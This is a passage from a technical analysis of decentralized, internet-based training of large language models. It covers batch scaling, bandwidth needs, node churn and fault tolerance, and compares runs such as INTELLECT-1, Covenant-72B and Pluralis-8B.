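| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text. A batch ten times larger reduces the number of exchanges by 45 percent but requires 5.5 times as much computation. Increasing the batch size further can never reduce the exchanges by more than half.

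With a fixed amount of text, too large a batch produces a worse model. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model of 610 million parameters with batches of 63 to 8,064 sequences, readjusting one of the settings for each batch size. Loss was lowest, at 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch. It rose to 2.637 with eight times as many and 2.891 with 32 times as many.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the useful batch grows. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch grows with about the 0.5 power of the amount of text, while the optimal batch, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text, grows with about the 0.4 power. Neither depends on model size for a given amount of text. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, obtained an exponent of 0.57 for the optimal batch and compared it with three earlier results ranging from 0.38 to 0.69.

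The next table shows how the exponent affects the bandwidth needed to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text in the same time.

| Exponent for batch growth | Where it comes from | Increase, whole model on each node | Increase, fixed slice on each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Batch stays the same | 100× | 10× |
| 0.3 | Epoch AI's assumption | 50× | 5× |
| 0.38 | Bergsma and colleagues, optimal batch | 42× | 4.2× |
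| 0.5 | Bergsma and colleagues, critical batch | 32× | 3.2× |
| 0.57 | Schaipp, optimal batch | 27× | 2.7× |
| 0.69 | DeepSeek's 2024 rule, optimal batch | 20× | 2× |
| 1 | Batch grows as fast as the text | 10× | No increase |

The bandwidth needed rises with model size under every published estimate. It would stay constant only if each node held a fixed-size slice of the model and the batch size grew in proportion to the amount of training text.

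The estimates also recommend different batch sizes for the same run. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a batch of 19 million tokens and the DeepSeek rule gives 99 million. DeepSeek used 63 million. These formulas come from much smaller runs, so none of them is reliable evidence for the largest run in a projection.

Training a smaller model on more text helps somewhat, because the useful batch size grows with the amount of text. Starting from a Chinchilla-sized run, a developer could quarter the model and quadruple the text without changing the total computation. If the batch size grows as the 0.3 power of the amount of text, the batch could be 1.5 times as large, and the bandwidth needed for whole replicas would fall by a third. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter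 beat models of 610 million trained on 20, in both time and computation. However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that training on more text can also require more sequential steps, which adds waiting time when latency is the bottleneck.

### The square-cube law

As a model grows, computation increases faster than the activation traffic between machines. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes a number of operations proportional to n³, but each matrix has only n² entries to send. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law of distributed training.

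In a language model, a layer that represents each token with d numbers has about 12d² parameters and performs about 72d² FLOP per token in the forward and backward passes. For each token, neighboring pipeline stages send only d activations in one direction and d gradients in the other. Doubling d therefore quadruples the computation in each layer but only doubles the traffic, so the computation per bit sent doubles.

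To test this, Ryabinin and colleagues connected single-GPU servers at 500 megabits per second and put one layer on each. They used NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, and compared layers of three sizes. The table shows the share of time the GPUs spent computing.

| Round-trip latency | Layers of BERT's base model | Layers of width 4,096 | GPT-3-sized layers, width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added latency | 18% | 32% | 82% |
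| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 200 milliseconds | 2% | 10% | 49% |

Wide layers also tolerate latency better, because a fixed delay is a smaller part of a longer computation. But faster chips undo some of the gain, because they need the next activations sooner. In a later test, Ryabinin and colleagues used 8-bit activations and a model whose layers share parameters. With 400 T4 GPUs, which are relatively slow, training ran at 92 percent of the speed it would have had with a perfect network, compared with only 66 percent for 56 faster A100s.

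The square-cube law does little to help tensor parallelism at these speeds. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that splitting individual layers over 500-megabit links would become practical only at layer widths above 65,536, more than five times the width of their GPT-3-sized layers.

Avraham and colleagues extend the argument in their scaling analysis for Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B. The computation per bit sent grows with the width of the model, the number of layers in each stage and the degree of compression. They also see signs that wider models allow stronger compression, though they don't claim a general rule from two models. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 40 coordinates for a width of 2,048, a 51-fold reduction, while Pluralis-8B needed about 51 for a width of 5,120, a 100-fold reduction.

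This advantage requires the nodes' memory to grow as well. The following table, again original arithmetic, assumes one layer per node, a width 128 times the number of layers, and 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The upload speeds are those needed for a node sustaining 50 trillion FLOP per second to never wait for activations, sent at 32 bits per number.

| | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
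|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 37 | 80 | 172 |
| Width | 4,700 | 10,200 | 22,000 |
| Memory to train one layer | 4.3 GB | 20 GB | 93 GB |
| Upload speed, uncompressed | 9.4 Gbit/s | 4.4 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s |
| Upload speed, 100-fold compression | 94 Mbit/s | 44 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |

The needed speed falls by about half with each tenfold increase in model size, as the square-cube law predicts, but the memory for one layer more than quadruples. A node with a fixed 20 gigabytes could hold more than four layers of the smallest model and would need only 2.0 gigabits per second without compression. The same node could hold just one layer of the 100-billion-parameter model and would need 4.4 gigabits per second. It couldn't hold even one layer of the largest model.

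For a node with fixed memory, a wider model therefore increases the traffic. The node does the same computation per token, because it holds the same number of parameters, but it sends more numbers at each boundary. If width grows with the cube root of model size, as in the table, the required bandwidth does too. This growth is slow, about 2.2-fold for a model ten times as large, and it ends when a single layer no longer fits in the node's memory.

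Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that memory limits the number of layers per stage. They conclude that developers will therefore add stages and that the ratio will improve more slowly. Their formula supports this conclusion only if the number of layers per stage stays constant, which requires more memory as layers get wider.

### Longer runs or more nodes

Avraham and colleagues conclude that communication becomes less of a constraint as models grow, for both pipeline and data parallelism. This appears to contradict the exponents of 0.7 and 1.7 because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed.

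For data parallelism, the analysis assumes a fixed batch size and a fixed number of workers. A stage with ten times as many parameters has ten times as much to average, but its workers also take ten times as long to complete a step, so the share of time spent on averaging stays the same. This cancellation, derived above, is correct under those assumptions.

With a fixed number of nodes, a larger model takes longer to train. Pluralis-8B took 40 days. On the same nodes, a model ten times as large would take about 400 days with the same amount of text, and about 4,000 days, or 11 years, with ten times as much text. Developers can avoid the delay by adding nodes, but then each training step becomes shorter and the required bandwidth rises.

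A long training run is a poor option because better methods and chips keep appearing. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that hardware performance for the same price rises 35% a year. A developer who starts later can therefore overtake one who started earlier with older methods. By this reasoning, a run longer than about nine months (plausibly 6 to 14) isn't worthwhile.

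Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, and it expects them to reach that limit around 2027. A volunteer project could accept a longer run because it has less to lose commercially, but its model would no longer be at the frontier when finished. Extending the 90-day runs in the first table to nine months would cut the needed bandwidth to a third, which would not offset the fivefold increase that fixed slices need for a model ten times as large.

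### Mixture-of-experts models

Model size cancels only if every parameter takes part in the computation for every token. Mixture-of-experts models don't meet this condition. The tokens in a batch together use all the experts, so the gradient covers all parameters, while the computation for each token covers only the active ones. The ratio of exchange time to computing time becomes:

b × F × R ÷ (3 × W × B) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

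DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the additional factor is 671 ÷ 37, or about 18. With the same nodes, links and batch, its chips would spend about 18 times as long exchanging data for each second of computing as chips training a model that uses all its parameters.

The mixture-of-experts penalty is somewhat smaller when the models compared take the same total computation. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By Chinchilla scaling, the same computation could train a dense model of 166 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. To finish in 90 days with a whole replica on each node, the dense model would need about 110 gigabits per second per node, compared with 1,300 for DeepSeek-V3. The mixture-of-experts model needs about 12 times as much bandwidth because its gradient is four times as large and its training takes nearly three times as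 many steps.

The square-cube law also helps these models less. An average DeepSeek-V3 layer has 11 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 600 million of them. If a node with eight consumer graphics cards, sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second in total, held one such layer, it would need to upload about 50 gigabits of activations per second to stay busy, or 500 megabits after 100-fold compression. That is about eight times Epoch AI's figure of 60 megabits per second for a typical home upload. The same node would need only about 160 megabits per second after compression if it held a layer of the 1-trillion-parameter model in the table, which uses all its parameters for every token.

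However, each replica of a mixture-of-experts model occupies more nodes, so a network of a given size contains fewer replicas, which limits the loss of quality from dividing the work among them. At 1 billion parameters per node, 8,500 nodes could hold about 13 replicas of DeepSeek-V3 or 51 replicas of the 166-billion-parameter model.

Mixture-of-experts models might also tolerate larger batches, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found no research establishing how much larger. In their formula for data centers, adding experts allows larger efficient runs only if the batch size grows faster than the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 18, so the batch would have to be more than four times as large.

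### The limits inside data centers

Data centers eventually face the same problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on NVIDIA's H100, a leading GPU at the time, and searched for the fastest way to divide each run among the GPUs, assuming that none ever fail. They consider efficiency substantially reduced once each GPU does less than 80 percent of the work it could do alone. They estimate that models that use all their parameters reach this point at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and mixture-of-experts models at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

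More GPUs can share a calculation only if each one gets a smaller piece. Because of the square-cube law, halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the computation for multiplying them to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. When the pieces become small enough, moving data takes longer than computing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this happens with a model of about 15 trillion parameters.

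This limit depends heavily on how fast the batch grows with model size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume roughly cube-root growth. Epoch AI reports that an exponent of 0.47, from a study published days before its article, would raise the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The faster growth in DeepSeek's rule would raise it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The later work by Bergsma and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5 for the critical batch, which supports a limit closer to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

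Hardware has also improved since 2024. The simulation used servers in which the fastest links connected eight GPUs, whereas current racks connect up to 72. In a hypothetical case where the fastest links joined any number of H100s, the limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹, so the original figure now looks cautious.

Latency sets a harder limit, because adding bandwidth or GPUs doesn't help. A Chinchilla-sized run takes 20N ÷ B steps. If GPUs share every layer, each step includes four matrix multiplications per layer that must happen in sequence, and each takes at least a fixed time. The largest possible model is therefore:

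N = run length × B ÷ (80 × number of layers × latency)

For a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP of training compute. With a latency of 100 milliseconds, as between distant homes, the limit falls to 39 billion parameters, which is another reason not to use tensor parallelism over the internet.

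Pipeline parallelism avoids most of those delays, but the batch size limits it too. In the pipelines described here, a sequence occupies one node at a time. In the 90-day run with 1 trillion parameters, each batch of 69 million tokens contains about 17,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. At most 17,000 of the 310,000 nodes could work at once, so at least 94 percent would be idle even with unlimited bandwidth and no latency. The run with 100 billion parameters doesn't have this problem because it has 8,400 sequences per batch for 3,100 nodes.

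Developers could reduce the idle time by using fewer but faster nodes. If each node were a cluster of eight GPUs like those DeepSeek used, the largest run would need about 5,600 nodes, fewer than the number of sequences. Nodes could also start on the next batch before the previous one is finished, but they would then calculate gradients from outdated parameters. On single consumer cards running at 50 trillion FLOP per second, one sequence would take about eight minutes to pass through all the layers and back, and the run would have to complete 18 steps in that time to stay on schedule.

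## Slow, failing and departing machines

The calculations so far assume that every node works at a steady speed and stays until the end of the run. Home machines differ widely in speed and, according to the fourth premise of the infeasibility argument, are unreliable. A larger model makes the problem worse because it needs more nodes.

### Why one machine can stop a run

A standard training step waits for every gradient, so one node that finishes late, called a straggler, delays all the others. Snewin estimates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that an NVIDIA T4 would need 0.25 to 0.35 seconds for a batch that an RTX 3090 processes in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds. If 99 RTX 3090s and one T4 each processed one such batch per step, the 3090s would be idle about 80 percent of the time.

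A machine that leaves does more damage. Standard communication software fixes the list of participants when a run starts. Avraham and colleagues explain that if one disappears during an all-reduce, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the software ends the whole job.

Data centers deal with machine failures by restarting training quickly. When a team trained the 65-billion-parameter model K2 on 480 GPUs, a single GPU failure meant restarting everything, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). The team kept four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use. After a failure, it swapped in a spare and resumed from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

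Larger clusters fail more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78 percent of them. This amounts to one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, or almost six years of running a single GPU. Automated recovery still let Meta spend more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

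Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found a somewhat higher rate in one of Meta's research clusters, about one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours. The time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs, so they project a failure every 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 GPUs. They also give a formula for the share of time spent on useful work. Without the time needed to save checkpoints and wait for free machines, it is roughly:

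useful share = 1 − (restart time + half the time between checkpoints) ÷ time between failures

The formula includes half the checkpoint interval because a failure happens, on average, midway between two checkpoints. With a failure every three hours, a five-minute restart and hourly checkpoints, a run loses 19 percent of its time. Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes cuts the loss to about 6 percent. The formula works only if the time between failures is much longer than the time a restart takes, which is not the case for home machines.

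### How often home machines leave

If 10,000 home nodes each stay for 12 hours (43,200 seconds) on average, and a new node replaces each one that leaves, then one node leaves about every 4 seconds. If the software restarted after each departure, it would lose another node long before it was running again, so the run would never advance.

The chance that nobody leaves during an exchange can be calculated in the same way. If departures are independent and equally likely at any time, a node with an average stay of τ remains for the next t seconds with probability exp(−t ÷ τ). For N nodes, these probabilities multiply:

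chance that nobody leaves = exp(−N × t ÷ τ)

The table applies the formula to an average stay of 12 hours.

| Nodes | Time between departures | Nobody leaves in 1 second | In 30 seconds | In 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 minutes | 99.8% | 93% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 43 seconds | 98% | 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 seconds | 79% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

An average stay of twelve hours may be too pessimistic. The Pluralis-8B run lost 607 nodes in about five weeks while keeping about 61 contributors connected, which implies an average stay of 3.4 days. Even at that rate, a network of 10,000 nodes would lose one every 30 seconds, and a ten-minute exchange would almost never finish with every node still connected. Nodes also leave in groups, for example when a cloud provider has an outage, so the formula understates how many can leave at once.

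However, these probabilities matter only for software that needs every node. If an exchange can finish without the missing nodes, the relevant figure is the share that leave during it. That share is about t ÷ τ, whether the network has 100 nodes or 10,000. With an average stay of 12 hours, a 30-second exchange loses 0.07 percent of its nodes and a ten-minute exchange loses 1.4 percent. Churn, the constant joining and leaving of nodes, therefore rules out the standard method but not necessarily methods that tolerate missing nodes.

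### Rerouting around lost nodes

When a model is split across machines, losing one node breaks every pipeline that passes through it. SWARM, the system that Ryabinin and colleagues used to test the square-cube law, avoids this by having no fixed pipelines. Several nodes hold the same stage, and coordinating programs called trainers choose one of them for each piece of text:

1. The trainer looks up which nodes currently serve the next stage. This list is stored in a distributed hash table, a directory spread over the participants' own machines.
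2. It sends the activations to the node with the smallest total processing time so far. A node that takes half as long per sample therefore receives twice as many.
3. If the node doesn't answer, the trainer stops using it for a while and sends the same activations to another node in that stage.

Training can continue as long as each stage of the model has at least one working node. Larger models have more stages that can go missing, so they need more copies of each. If nodes stay for 12 hours and each takes half an hour to replace, each place in the network is empty 4 percent of the time. If departures are independent, three nodes holding the same stage would all be missing for only eight minutes in a 90-day run. But if DeepSeek-V3 were divided into 671 stages of 1 billion parameters, with three copies of each, at least one stage would be missing about 4 percent of the time. Five copies of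 each would reduce this to less than 0.01 percent.

Uneven losses are a more common problem. The stage with the fewest nodes slows down all the others, so SWARM moves nodes from the least busy stage to the busiest. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using a 32-hour record of how many T4 servers had been available during their experiment. Without rebalancing, the pipeline averaged 83 percent of the best possible throughput and dropped to 45 percent in the last hour. With a move allowed every five minutes, it averaged 96 percent, and 89 percent in the last hour. The drawback is that a node must download the parameters of its new stage each time it moves.

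Rerouting can also give slow machines priority over faster ones. The original SWARM put newly joined machines at the front of the queue to measure their speed quickly. In Node0, Pluralis's earlier public run, slow machines that kept joining and leaving therefore received work before faster ones, and Snewin reports that throughput fell significantly. Putting newly joined machines at the back of the queue solved the problem.

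Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, makes nodes easier to replace by having each one discard its activations after passing on its result. The trainer keeps a copy of the node's input. For the backward pass, the node receives that input again and repeats the forward calculation, which adds about a third to its computing work.

Any node in the stage could do the backward pass, but Agora's replicas differ slightly because they average their parameters only occasionally to save bandwidth. Another node would therefore calculate the gradient for a slightly different model. In a test by Avraham and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher when the backward pass went to a random node than when it returned to the node that had done the forward pass. Agora now uses another node only when the original one is unavailable.

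### Averaging without everyone

Nodes that hold the same part of the model must still average their parameters or gradients. In the method Node0 used, each node collects one slice of these values from the whole group and averages it. If one of three nodes fails midway, its third of the values is not averaged, and the other nodes keep their own values for that third. The round finishes, but the replicas diverge. Snewin reports that some Node0 nodes averaged successfully with only 10 percent of their peers. Pluralis accepted these failures because repeating every incomplete round would have taken too long. To limit the divergence, it averaged a small share of the parameters every five steps.

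Agora reduces the damage from departing contributors by averaging only on Pluralis's own machines. Contributors send their values and receive the result. If a contributor disappears, the average lacks only that contributor's values, whereas losing an averaging machine leaves a slice unaveraged for the whole stage. The design therefore depends on a group of stable machines run by one organization.

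*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which Google developed for data centers. Each replica trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its parameters to a central program. The program waits only for a minimum number of replicas, then uses any time left before the result is due as a grace window for slower ones to join. Replicas that have processed more text since their last update count for more in the average. A replica that misses a round continues training and receives the update later.

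In a simulation where each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips had a failure about every 26 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, which had to pause and regroup after each failure, the cluster used 58 percent of its capacity for useful work. Dividing the cluster into eight independent replicas raised this to 88 percent, and dividing it into 16 raised it to 93 percent. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with independent replicas under the simulated failures, using far fewer real chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests. Ordinary training averaged 69.7 under the same failure rate and 70.1 without failures.

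Starting too early harms the model. In another test, eight replicas ran on two types of Google's chips, and the slowest replica was 18 percent slower than the fastest even before the researchers added further variation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model under three rules.

| Rule for each exchange | Useful share of capacity | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
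| Start when one replica is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Start when one is ready, after a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, most exchanges included only one replica, so the replicas hardly benefited from one another's work. A short wait restored quality without leaving chips idle.

This evidence applies only partly to home networks. Each of Google's replicas was a group of chips inside a data center, with fast links and its own recovery software. If 671 home nodes shared a replica and stayed for 12 hours on average, the replica would lose a node about every minute. Waiting for fewer replicas doesn't help if every replica is constantly breaking, so a home network would also need to reroute work around lost nodes within each replica.

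### Tolerance for uneven speeds

Sending more work to faster nodes removes most of the waiting, but some replicas then learn from much more text than others. To test whether this harms training, Avraham and colleagues slowed the connections of some nodes in a 1-billion-parameter run. The slowest group processed about a tenth as much text as the fastest node in its stage. About 87 nodes joined and 87 left during the test, but the loss still generally followed that of a run with equal speeds where no nodes joined or left.

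After the researchers added 36 nodes with a latency of 80 milliseconds, some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes, and the loss fell more slowly. Seven of the new nodes shut themselves down after repeatedly failing to finish a round. Learning sped up again as averaging times recovered.

### What newcomers must do first

A node that joins midway needs the current parameters of its part of the model and AdamW's two running averages. Together these take up 12 bytes per parameter, so a node whose part has 1 billion parameters must download 12 gigabytes, which takes eight minutes at 200 megabits per second. Downloading the same data for all of DeepSeek-V3 would take 3.7 days, so a participant who stayed for 12 hours would leave before it finished. The model therefore has to be split so that participants can come and go, as well as to fit in each node's memory.

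Supplying these downloads also takes bandwidth. If 10,000 nodes each stay for 12 hours, a newcomer arrives about every 4 seconds, and sending each one 12 gigabytes requires a steady 22 gigabits per second. In Node0, newcomers downloaded 2.4 gigabytes per layer from nodes that were already training. Agora instead gives contributors a saved copy from cloud storage. This avoids burdening the training nodes, but the copy is usually out of date by the time the download ends.

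An outdated replica would pull the average backward, so Agora makes newcomers catch up in two phases:

- For 400 steps, one full cycle of Agora's averaging, the node only receives averages, so by the end it has a recent value for every parameter.
- For another 100 steps, the node processes text and updates its own parameters, but the others ignore its values when averaging. This gives AdamW's running averages time to adjust. The influence of the outdated values on the slower-changing average that scales each update falls to about 0.6 percent.

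Steps in the Pluralis-8B run took about 50 seconds, so the two phases lasted almost seven hours. If departures are equally likely at any time, the share of all node-hours that comes after this warm-up is exp(−warm-up time ÷ average stay). With the 3.4-day average stay estimated above, 92 percent of the contributed time would be fully useful. With 12-hour stays, only 56 percent would be. For a system like Agora, churn therefore does much more harm through the time nodes spend catching up than through the few nodes that vanish during an exchange.

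Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss when newcomers became full participants, so the phases protected the model. A shorter catch-up period would require averaging the parameters more often, which would use more bandwidth.

### Agora's network and failure tests

Admission tests keep out nodes that would slow down the rest. To set the limits for Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues first estimated the worst-case traffic a contributor would have to handle in each direction. The estimate was 113 megabits per second if nodes averaged their parameters in 16 bits, and 186 megabits per second if they used 32 bits.

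They then connected four of their own nodes to 16 simulated contributors in one data center and slowed the contributors' links. The researchers used simple layers in place of the real model but kept the messages as large as in Pluralis-8B. They tested links of 200 megabits per second at round-trip latencies from 0 to 120 milliseconds, in steps of 20, and links of 50 and 100 megabits per second at 100 milliseconds.

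At 200 megabits per second, fewer than 15 percent of averaging rounds failed, and the average round took less than 30 seconds. Slower connections failed more often. But the researchers counted a round as failed if a node missed any part of the result, and in every setting nodes received close to 100 percent of the averaged numbers. High latency mainly slowed training. At 120 milliseconds of latency, averaging took more than 2.5 times as long as with no added latency.

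Avraham and colleagues therefore required bandwidth of at least 200 megabits per second and latency of at most 80 milliseconds. Contributors also needed a 24-gigabyte graphics card and 80 gigabytes of main memory. The bandwidth requirement applied to downloads, but contributors also have to upload activations and parameters. The median US home upload speed, 68 megabits per second, is below even the lower estimate. The simulated links were also steadier than real ones, so the test results are a best case.

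Next, the researchers shut down nodes on purpose. In a five-stage network, they removed one, three or five contributors while those nodes were sending parameters for averaging. The remaining nodes still received more than 90 percent of the parameters they were due, and later rounds ran normally. In a seven-stage network, they removed four of the machines that did the averaging. This left some rounds incomplete, but the next ones recovered.

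These tests measured only whether messages arrived. To test whether the model still learned, Avraham and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with four stages and 16 nodes per stage. After about 4,400 steps, they made some nodes hang or disconnect during averaging. They also added nodes that failed in one round out of five, then in every second round, and finally in every round without leaving the run.

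Learning slowed most while fewer than about 85 percent of the expected nodes completed each round. The loss stayed around 3.1 between steps 9,000 and 12,000. Once the last faulty nodes were gone, at about step 14,000, the loss fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test. The 85 percent threshold comes from one small model and a mixture of failures, so it is only a rough guide for larger runs.

Ordinary departures would rarely push participation that low. With 12-hour stays, an exchange would have to last almost two hours to lose 15 percent of its nodes. Nodes that stay connected but repeatedly fail to finish are more dangerous because they can lower participation in every round. Agora's software therefore shuts down a node that fails two of three consecutive rounds. The node can rejoin, but it has to catch up again.

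### Faulty and malicious contributions

A node can also finish on time and send wrong numbers. Gradients differ from one batch to the next, so an unusual one may be an error or reflect unusual text. The surest check is to repeat the calculation, but repeating every calculation would double the work.

Faults of this kind occur even in data centers with trusted machines. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from ByteRobust, a reliability system that ByteDance used on 9,600 GPUs. In three months, ByteRobust recorded 38,236 failures with an explicit error and 5,948 without one. It found the failures without an error by looking for sudden jumps in the loss or the gradients, which appear only after a fault has affected training.

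Participants in an open run may also cheat. Snewin gives the example of a node that sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than real ones. Averaging weakens a bad contribution but doesn't make it harmless. If 14 nodes send the value 1 and a fifteenth sends 1,001, the average is about 68. Less extreme values do less damage but are harder to notice.

Node0 checked only that participants were running unmodified software, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification. Agora makes the same check and also gives each admitted node a short-lived signed credential. Nodes refuse connections from anyone without a valid credential, and the organizers can exclude a participant by not renewing theirs. These measures control who takes part but don't show that a gradient is correct.

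Excluding participants is also less effective if they can return under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) assumes that most participants in an open network are honest but some are malicious, and that an attacker can run several nodes or rejoin with new identities. Snewin expects that open runs will eventually need both checks on the work done in each stage and training methods that tolerate false contributions.

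## What has been trained over the internet so far

The main evidence that large models can be trained over the internet comes from four pretraining runs. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024, and *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the run. Nous Research trained Consilience 40B in 2025, Covenant AI published Covenant-72B in March 2026, and Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026. Covenant AI describes its run as the largest of its kind in both model size and computation, and the more recent Pluralis-8B is much smaller.

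The computation figures in the table assume six FLOP per parameter for each token, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured the total.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 73 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Computation | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
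| Nodes at one time | Up to 14 | – | 17 on average, at most 20 | About 105, including 61 from contributors |
| Hardware per node | 8 H100 GPUs | – | At least 8 B200 GPUs | 1 GPU, often a consumer card |
| Link speed | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | – | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up (stated) | 0.2–7.7 Gbit/s down for contributors |
| Time spent computing | 83–96% | – | 94.5% | GPUs busy 54% of the time |
| Quality | Close to LLaMA-7B, which took a third less computation | Well below LLaMA-2-7B, which took less than a third of the computation | Similar to LLM360 K2, which took slightly more computation | Loss slightly higher than in a data-center run with the same compression |

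The time shares are not fully comparable. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they are the percentage of time nodes were not exchanging data. For Pluralis-8B, the figure is average GPU utilization, which also falls when a node is waiting for work.

### How ordinary the machines were

The nodes of INTELLECT-1 were servers in up to eight data centers on three continents. Each server had eight H100s, among the most powerful GPUs then available. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the servers, but the hardware was the same kind that AI companies use.

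Covenant-72B required even more powerful nodes. According to *Covenant-72B*, each participant was expected to have at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, and some had more. At eight GPUs per node, the average of 16.9 nodes is about 135 GPUs. Anyone with such a server could join without approval, but few individuals own one.

Both projects needed such servers because they used only data parallelism between nodes, so each node had to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training Covenant-72B takes about 1.2 terabytes of memory per copy, which would require 49 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each. INTELLECT-1 takes 160 gigabytes, which would require seven such cards.

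Pluralis-8B came much closer to running on ordinary hardware because it split the model into seven pipeline stages. Avraham and colleagues excluded most data-center GPUs to test the system under difficult conditions. Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, both consumer cards. Another 22 percent had an L40S, a data-center card, and the rest had professional workstation cards.

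However, many of these nodes were probably not home computers. Half of them had more than about 500 gigabytes of main memory, which is typical of a server. The share of consumer cards also fell during the run. The RTX 4090 fell from about 32 percent of connected contributors to 9 percent, while the RTX 5090 rose from 17 to 31 percent. The L40S rose from 29 to 35 percent and was the most common card by late June.

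Pluralis's earlier run, Node0, used slower connections and many more machines. Snewin reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs took part in training the 7.5-billion-parameter model, some over connections of only 80 megabits per second.

### How much the connections carried

INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 100 local steps, or 38 minutes, between exchanges. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds with nodes in Europe as well, and 469 seconds with nodes in Asia too. The nodes therefore spent 96, 86 and 83 percent of their time computing, respectively.

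These times show how fast the links were in practice. In a ring of 14 nodes, each node sends about 149 gigabits per exchange at 8 bits per number. Sending that in 469 seconds works out to about 320 megabits per second, less than the 500 that Jaghouar and colleagues give for their slowest links. Connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, and one slow link delays the whole ring. Prime Intellect therefore kept measuring the speed between nodes and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst links. Jaghouar and colleagues also concluded that their private network software, which encrypted the traffic, had become a bottleneck between continents.

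Covenant-72B's nodes computed for 20 minutes at a time and then needed an average of 70 seconds to exchange their updates. *Covenant-72B* gives these times for 20 nodes, none of which exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. But those speeds don't fit the other figures in the paper:

1. Each node sends 64 of every 4,096 entries, at 14 bits per entry including its position. For 72.7 billion parameters, that is about 16 gigabits.
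2. Uploading 16 gigabits at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange.
3. Each node then downloads the messages of the 19 others, about 300 gigabits in total. At 500 megabits per second, this takes ten minutes.

Each node would have to download at more than 4 gigabits per second to finish within 70 seconds. The speeds may have been meant as megabytes per second, which would cut the calculated time to about a minute and a half. Either way, the figure of 94.5 percent of time spent computing is not good evidence of how the system performs on a 500-megabit connection. At the stated speeds, the system would spend about 62 percent of its time computing if nodes uploaded and downloaded one after the other.

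Both runs would still have been possible over slower links. With a typical US home connection, which uploads at 68 megabits per second and downloads at 316, an exchange would take about 36 minutes for INTELLECT-1 and about 20 for Covenant-72B. In both cases, the servers would still compute for about half the time. The servers are therefore much further from ordinary home equipment than the connections these runs needed.

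In Pluralis-8B, contributors also had to exchange activations continuously. In the middle stages, the median wait for data was 139 milliseconds per batch, compared with 276 milliseconds of computing. But nodes with fast chips and slow connections waited 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as they computed.

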